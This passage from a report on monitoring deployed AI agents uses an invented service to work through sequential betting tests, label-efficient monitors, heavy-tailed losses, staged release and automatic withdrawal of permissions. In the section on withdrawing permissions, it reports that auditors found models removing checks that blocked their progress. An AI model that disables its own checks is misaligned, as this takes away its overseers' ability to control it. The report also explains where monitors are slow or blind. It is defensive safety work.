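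Replay can supply the other parts of the estimate. It gives the failure rate in common states, and if reviewers estimate the repair time for each failure, those estimates provide milder losses for fitting the tail. The replayed logs show how much use falls in each state and how often faults occur. For cells of the grid with no severe failures, the company can use the upper bound on the severe failure rate. If 1,000 tasks a month fall in a cell with a bound of 1 in 10,000, that cell adds at most 0.1 severe failures a month to the forecast, at 95% confidence. An untested cell has no such bound, so the company may prefer to block that combination of permissions and task length until it has tested it.

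## Monitoring after release and deciding when to stop

Once a system is in use, its developer can count severe failures as they happen or watch for changes that make them more likely. In the invented agent service, failures above 100 hours rise from 0.64 to 2.56 a month when long tasks grow from 5% to 20% of use. The company needs about two months to establish that something has changed if it counts these failures, but about a minute if it tracks the share of long tasks.

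Both figures assume a *sequential test* with a 5% false alarm rate. The company can check the results after every task, for as long as it likes, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If an analyst instead runs an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

### Testing by betting

A sequential test can take the form of a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets, before each task, that long tasks make up more than 5% of use. Every long task multiplies the stake by 4, and every short task multiplies it by 0.842. If the share really is 5%, the bet is fair, because the stake stays the same on average:

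*0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1*

The company raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. In a fair game, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the gambler could plan to stop at 20 and would end with more than 1 on average, which no strategy can achieve in a fair game. This limit applies to the whole game, so the company can check the stake at any time.

If the share rises to 20%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0.842 = 0.14 per task. It has to grow by ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 21 tasks. The service handles about 23 tasks a minute, so this takes about a minute.

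For severe failures, the gambler multiplies the stake by 4 at each failure above 100 hours and lets it shrink by about 6% a day in between. This bet is fair at 0.64 severe failures a month. At 2.56 a month, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by 2.56 × ln 4 − 1.92 = 1.63 a month. At that rate, the stake would reach 20 in about 1.8 months, after nearly five severe failures. The actual average is slightly over two months and five or six failures, because the stake can pass 20 only when a failure occurs and usually overshoots.

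The same method works for any loss z between 0 and 1. If ε is the average loss the company allows, then

*new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (z − ε))*

Here λ is the size of the bet, which must stay below 1/ε so that the stake can't become negative. In the example, z is 1 for a long task and 0 for a short one, ε is 0.05, and λ is 3.16.

A bet of that size suits a rise to 20%. If the share of long tasks rose only to 10%, the stake would tend to shrink, and the company might never notice the doubling. With a smaller bet, the stake would reach 20 after about 145 tasks. Nobody knows the size of a change in advance, so in practice the tester sets each bet from the losses recorded so far. The game is fair only if no bet depends on the task it is about.

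### Choosing what to watch

A fourfold rise in severe failures can come from a change in the state mix, the failure rate or severity. The table gives an example of each and shows which simple signal detects it fastest. The detection times assume that the company knows the old rates, bets well and learns of each failure immediately.

| Invented example: what changes | Signal | Observations before an alarm | Time |
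|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks grow from 5% to 20% of use | Share of long tasks | 21 tasks | 1 minute |
| Long tasks fail four times as often | Failures on long tasks | 5 failures | 4 hours |
| Repairs on long tasks take about twice as long | Share of long-task failures above 10 hours | 31 failures | 5 days |
| Any of these | Failures above 100 hours | 5 failures | 1.8 months |

Near misses, such as blocked destructive commands, can be another early signal. If these commands doubled from 300 to 600 a month, the value of a bet on their number would reach 20 within a day.

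An alarm that can go off after only a minute of data will also react to harmless patterns. If customers start most of their long tasks in the evening, the share of long tasks may reach 20% every night although the monthly average is still 5%. The company should therefore compare whole days or weeks. It should also base the allowed share on how many severe failures to expect. At the old failure rate and severity, 78,000 long tasks a month would produce one severe failure on average, so a company that can tolerate one a month might allow a share of 7.8%.

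The share of long tasks is a useful warning only if the company already knows that long tasks fail worse ("Testing whether the tail depends on the state"). Otherwise, the rise from 5% to 20% would look like ordinary growth. The link between task length and failure can also change, for example when a new model version fails less often on long tasks but does more damage on short ones. The company may also not be tracking the variable that matters, such as the number of agents working on the same database. It therefore has to count severe failures as well, which is slow but includes failures from causes that nobody thought of.

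### Tests for deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, introduced sequential monitoring of this kind. Their test raises an alarm only if the model's average loss rises by more than a chosen tolerance, whereas earlier tests raised one at any change in the model's inputs, even a harmless one. Before release, the tester uses a labelled sample to calculate an upper bound on the normal average loss. After release, the tester keeps updating a lower bound on the average loss so far, which is valid at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

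Judging from the inputs alone whether a shift matters is risky. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. The only distortion that consistently reduced its accuracy enough to raise an alarm was moving the digits to a different position in the image, which arguably looks the mildest to a person. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag line across them did not. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

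The average failure rate since release is slow to reflect a change in the current rate. Suppose the example service has run for a year at 0.64 severe failures a month when the rate jumps to 2.56. The average since release then takes six months to reach 1.28, twice the old rate.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the current expected loss is above the limit. They use the stake formula above and set each bet by

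*λ = (average loss − ε) / (variance + (average loss − ε)²)*

where the average and variance come from earlier losses, and λ has to stay between 0 and half of 1/ε. The bet is large when past losses have been well above the limit and have varied little.

In their main experiment, Timans and colleagues monitored many versions of a system that had to separate ordinary images from outliers. Each version had a different cut-off for calling an image an outlier, and the share of outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. They compared the betting method with a simple rule that raises an alarm as soon as the measured average error passes 10%. The false alarm limit was also 10%.

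| Images per step | Steps remembered | Simple average: delay in steps | Simple average: cut-offs with too many false alarms | Betting: delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| 1 | Last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| 10 | Last 50 | 68 | 4% | 176 |
| 50 | Last 50 | 74 | 0% | 131 |

Betting raised no false alarms in any of these settings, but it took longer than the simple average to raise an alarm. The simple average's measured delay is misleadingly short because alarms raised too early count as negative delays. Larger batches shorten the delay in steps but can require more labels in total. With 50 images per step, betting used about 6,550 images after the limit was passed, compared with 349 with one image per step.

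### Changes that come late

Timans and colleagues also show that betting takes longer to detect a change that comes later. The stake shrinks while the failure rate is normal, and must regain that loss before it can reach the alarm level. In the invented service, a year at the normal rate typically reduces the severe-failure stake to about four millionths. If the rate then rises to 2.56 a month, the stake takes more than nine months to reach the alarm level of 20, instead of the 1.8 months it would take if the rate had risen at the start.

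The company can avoid this by starting a new stake every month and raising an alarm when any of them reaches 20. The delay then stays at two to three months whenever the change comes. However, the guarantee is weaker because the 5% limit applies only to each stake separately, and the overall chance of a false alarm keeps growing as the company adds stakes. The company can still control the average wait before the first false alarm. By a 1971 result that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite, this wait is at least about 20 months if each monthly stake has a 5% false alarm rate.

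Another method, from *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), compares a range for the average loss calculated from the start of the record with ranges calculated backwards from the latest observation. It reports a change when the ranges no longer overlap. The more the average loss rises, the shorter the expected delay.

Monitoring many states increases the number of false alarms, just as testing many variables does. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% across 20 states, the company can allow each test 0.25%, which means waiting for the stake to reach 400 instead of 20. Each test then takes about twice as long, because the logarithm of 400 is twice that of 20.

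A burst of linked failures can also cause a false alarm. Three severe failures in one incident would multiply the stake by 64, even if the rate of incidents had not changed. The company should count them as one event, under the grouping rule it chose in advance.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

All these tests require knowing whether each output was a failure. Checking a long task may take a person an hour, so companies can usually check only a small sample.

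*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor image classifiers without needing labels after release. These classifiers keep adjusting their own parameters to the inputs they receive, a technique called *test-time adaptation*. This can help a model cope with new conditions, but it can also make the model collapse and give every image the same label. The monitor treats low confidence as a sign of a likely error. It uses 1,000 labelled examples from before release to choose the confidence threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and it chooses the threshold again as the model changes.

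The monitor raised no alarm on ordinary images or on satellite photographs whose gradual changes did little harm. On very noisy images, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method compared. It also detected a model that Schirmer and colleagues had deliberately made collapse. But for methods that adjust only a model's last layer, confidence was an unreliable signal, and the alarm failed under severe shifts. A signal based on how closely an image resembled a typical member of its class worked better.

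The guarantee against false alarms depends on an assumption about how well confidence tracks errors after release, and checking that assumption requires labels. A monitor based on confidence would also be little help when an agent deletes the wrong folder with high confidence.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from another AI model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

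*failure rate = grader's rate on unchecked outputs + (human rate − grader's rate) on checked outputs*

Suppose the grader flags 3% of the unchecked outputs as failures. On the checked outputs, people flag 2% and the grader flags 4%. The estimated failure rate is 3% + 2% − 4% = 1%. This estimate is right on average even if the grader is poor, and the company keeps measuring the grader's errors as conditions change. The full method also adjusts the grader's weight based on how well its labels have matched people's so far.

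Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small question-answering language model, with one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error since the start passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the human labels did so at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at about step 450. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with the grader and 800 without it. A version of Schirmer and colleagues' method raised no alarm, possibly because it works best on models that adapt and this one did not.

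These savings are useful but modest, and the failures were common. A random sample reviewed by humans would almost never contain a severe failure, so the correction would depend mainly on the grader's false flags. The method is better suited to milder failures that serve as early signals.

### Losses with no upper limit

The guarantees of all these tests hold only if losses have a known maximum. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that many measures, such as the share of wrong answers, meet this condition, but financial losses may not. Without a maximum, a very rare, very large loss can make up most of the average loss without appearing in the data. If one failure in a million takes ten million hours to repair, it adds ten hours to the average loss, but a record of a few thousand failures will almost certainly not include it.

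An analyst can avoid this problem by capping each loss or by counting losses above a limit. In the invented service, if the tail shape ξ for long tasks rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the scale σ stays the same, the average loss rises by 25% and the number of failures above 100 hours doubles.

| Invented example: what the company tests | Failures needed | Time | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, capped at 100 hours | 1,000 | 5 months | Losses of 100 and 10,000 hours look the same |
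| Share of failures above 10 hours | 1,900 | 10 months | Losses of 11 and 10,000 hours look the same |
| Share of failures above 100 hours | 2,600 | 13 months | Everything below 100 hours |

Capping is faster here because it uses more information from each loss. But the capped average rises by only 15%, so a manager who watches it would underestimate the change. A higher cap would include more of the tail, but a few huge losses would then dominate the stake, and the test would usually take longer. Counts are easier to explain and match a limit that the company has already set. A sensible compromise is to test the capped average and also report the number and full sizes of losses above the cap.

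### Changes in the shape of the tail

Those three tests can't show whether the tail's shape has changed, because longer repairs of every kind would also raise all three numbers. An analyst can test the shape separately by checking whether each loss above a threshold is also more than twice the threshold. If losses above the threshold follow a power law, the share that exceed twice the threshold is 2^(−1/ξ), which is 25% when ξ is 0.5 and 31.5% when ξ is 0.6. A bet on this share would need about 280 losses above the threshold. If the threshold is 10 hours, 28 losses exceed it each month, so collecting enough takes ten months.

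Even this assumes an exact power law above 10 hours, which the invented service doesn't have. If losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution whose scale may also have changed, the test needs about 1,400 failures. The company would collect that many in seven months if the formula fits all its failures on long tasks, but it would need more than four years if the formula fits only those above 10 hours. Detecting a very large change, such as ξ jumping from 0.5 to 1, would take only about 60 failures.

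During seven months at the new tail shape, the company could expect about nine failures above 100 hours. A tail-shape test is therefore too slow to use as an alarm, except for drastic changes. It works better for deciding when to refit the tail and revise the forecasts of the largest losses.

### False alarms against delay

The stake at which the company acts determines how often it acts on false alarms and how long it takes to respond to a real problem. The company can also tie several responses to the same stake, starting with the cheapest.

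| Stake | Chance of a false alarm | Delay when counting severe failures | Delay when tracking the share of long tasks | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At most 20% | 1.0 month | 12 tasks | Require approval before an agent deletes files |
| 20 | At most 5% | 1.8 months | 21 tasks | Withdraw permission to delete files on long tasks |
| 100 | At most 1% | 2.8 months | 33 tasks | Stop all long tasks |

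The delay grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the false alarm rate, so cutting that rate from 5% to 1% adds twelve tasks to the faster test. The same cut adds a month to the test for severe failures, and the company could expect two or three more severe failures in that month.

Whether an early response is worthwhile depends on how much work a false alarm would waste. A failure that takes more than 100 hours to repair takes 206 hours on average. If the rate has risen to 2.56 a month, acting at a stake of 5 instead of 20 prevents about 1.6 additional severe failures, or about 340 hours of repairs, provided that the response works. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance of such a rise, the expected saving is 34 hours. Acting at 5 also raises the chance of a false alarm by up to 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile as long as a false alarm wastes less than about 250 hours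 of work. Asking for approval before deletions may well waste less than that, but shutting down all long tasks would probably waste more.

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may take too long to raise an alarm when late detection does much more harm than a false alarm. They suggest limiting how often false alarms occur, as the monthly restarts do, instead of limiting the probability of ever raising one. Even this isn't enough if a single failure could be catastrophic, because all of these tests need some failures or warning signs before they raise an alarm. In that case, the company has to limit use without waiting for an alarm.

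### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a company caps use at a low level and raises the cap only if it records no severe failures. Each operating state should have its own cap. Otherwise, a company could reach 100,000 tasks with only a handful in the most dangerous state.

Suppose the invented company wants to let agents delete files on long tasks. It has run 1,000 tests without a severe failure, so by the rule of three the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If it allows 1,000 tasks in the first stage, it can expect at most three severe failures at that bound. If none occur, it has a record of 2,000 clean tasks and can allow 2,000 more with the same limit on expected failures. If each stage is free of severe failures, the company can keep doubling and cover all 50,000 monthly long tasks in the seventh stage. If it accepted only one expected severe failure per stage,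 each stage could be only a third as large as the record so far, and it would take nineteen stages to reach 50,000.

The company can apply the rule of three as often as it likes while the record is clean, since a record that is clean now was also clean at every earlier check. But the rule works only if there has been enough time to notice any failures. If customers typically take three weeks to notice missing files, a one-week stage can look clean when it isn't. The tasks in each stage also have to resemble those in the next. If the company begins with its most careful customers, it may learn little about the others from the early stages.

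### A budget for severe failures

A company can also agree in advance on how many severe failures it will accept in a period and what it will do if there are more. In the invented service, the company could set a limit of five per quarter and stop long tasks at the sixth failure. At the normal rate of 0.64 failures a month, the chance of six or more is 1.4% in any one quarter, and the chance that this happens in at least one of a year's four quarters is about 5%. At 2.56 a month, the chance of six or more in the first full quarter is 78%.

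With a smaller budget, the company would react sooner but would often stop the service by chance. It would exceed a budget of three in 13% of normal quarters, and about four years in ten would include at least one such quarter.

The budget limits the number of failures in any quarter, whatever their cause, while the stake tests whether the failure rate has risen. A company that uses up its budget through bad luck may still want to stop, because its customers are angry and it has to pay for repairs. Fixing the budget in advance also makes it harder for managers to explain away the sixth failure as a special case.

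Counting failures is not enough, because the losses have a heavy tail. In the invented service, a failure above 1,000 hours should occur only about once in 12 years. If one occurs, the company should stop and investigate immediately, however much of the budget is left, because either this was bad luck or the fitted tail is wrong.

### Withdrawing permissions automatically

If an alarm only sends an email, the service may run for hours before anybody reads it. At 23 tasks a minute, about 11,000 more tasks can run between an alarm at midnight and somebody seeing it at eight in the morning. The company can instead have software apply the less disruptive restrictions immediately, such as holding back new long tasks when their number reaches the monthly cap, and let a person decide when to lift them.

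An agent that loses a permission halfway through moving a database could leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished. The company could therefore withdraw the permission from new tasks first and stop tasks already under way at the next point where their work is consistent. The software that withdraws permissions must be outside the agent's control, since OpenAI's auditors have found models that removed checks blocking their progress. After each withdrawal, the log should record a new operating state so that analysts don't mix failures under the new limits with earlier ones.

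### Pausing and restoring a model

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had restored limited access to the long-running model it had paused because of failures in internal use. It said it had built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of *trajectories* (the full sequences of an agent's actions), and given users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

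Trajectory monitoring can catch harm that no single action reveals. For example, an agent might copy a folder, change who can open the copy and delete the original. Each step may be normal, but together they can lock a customer out of their files.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back a model. The case also supports staged release, because OpenAI found the failures while only a limited group was using the model. But this is one developer's account of its own decision, and it can't show how often similar failures go unnoticed.

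Deciding when to restore access is harder than deciding when to pause it. To show that a repair has brought the severe failure rate down to its old level or lower, the invented company would need about 234,000 long tasks without a severe failure, which it can't collect while long tasks are suspended. It could instead check that the repaired agent no longer fails in the situations that caused the pause, and that near misses and failures above 10 hours are back to normal in a small trial. It would then treat the repaired agent as a new operating state and start again with a low cap, since a repair that prevents the known failures may cause others.
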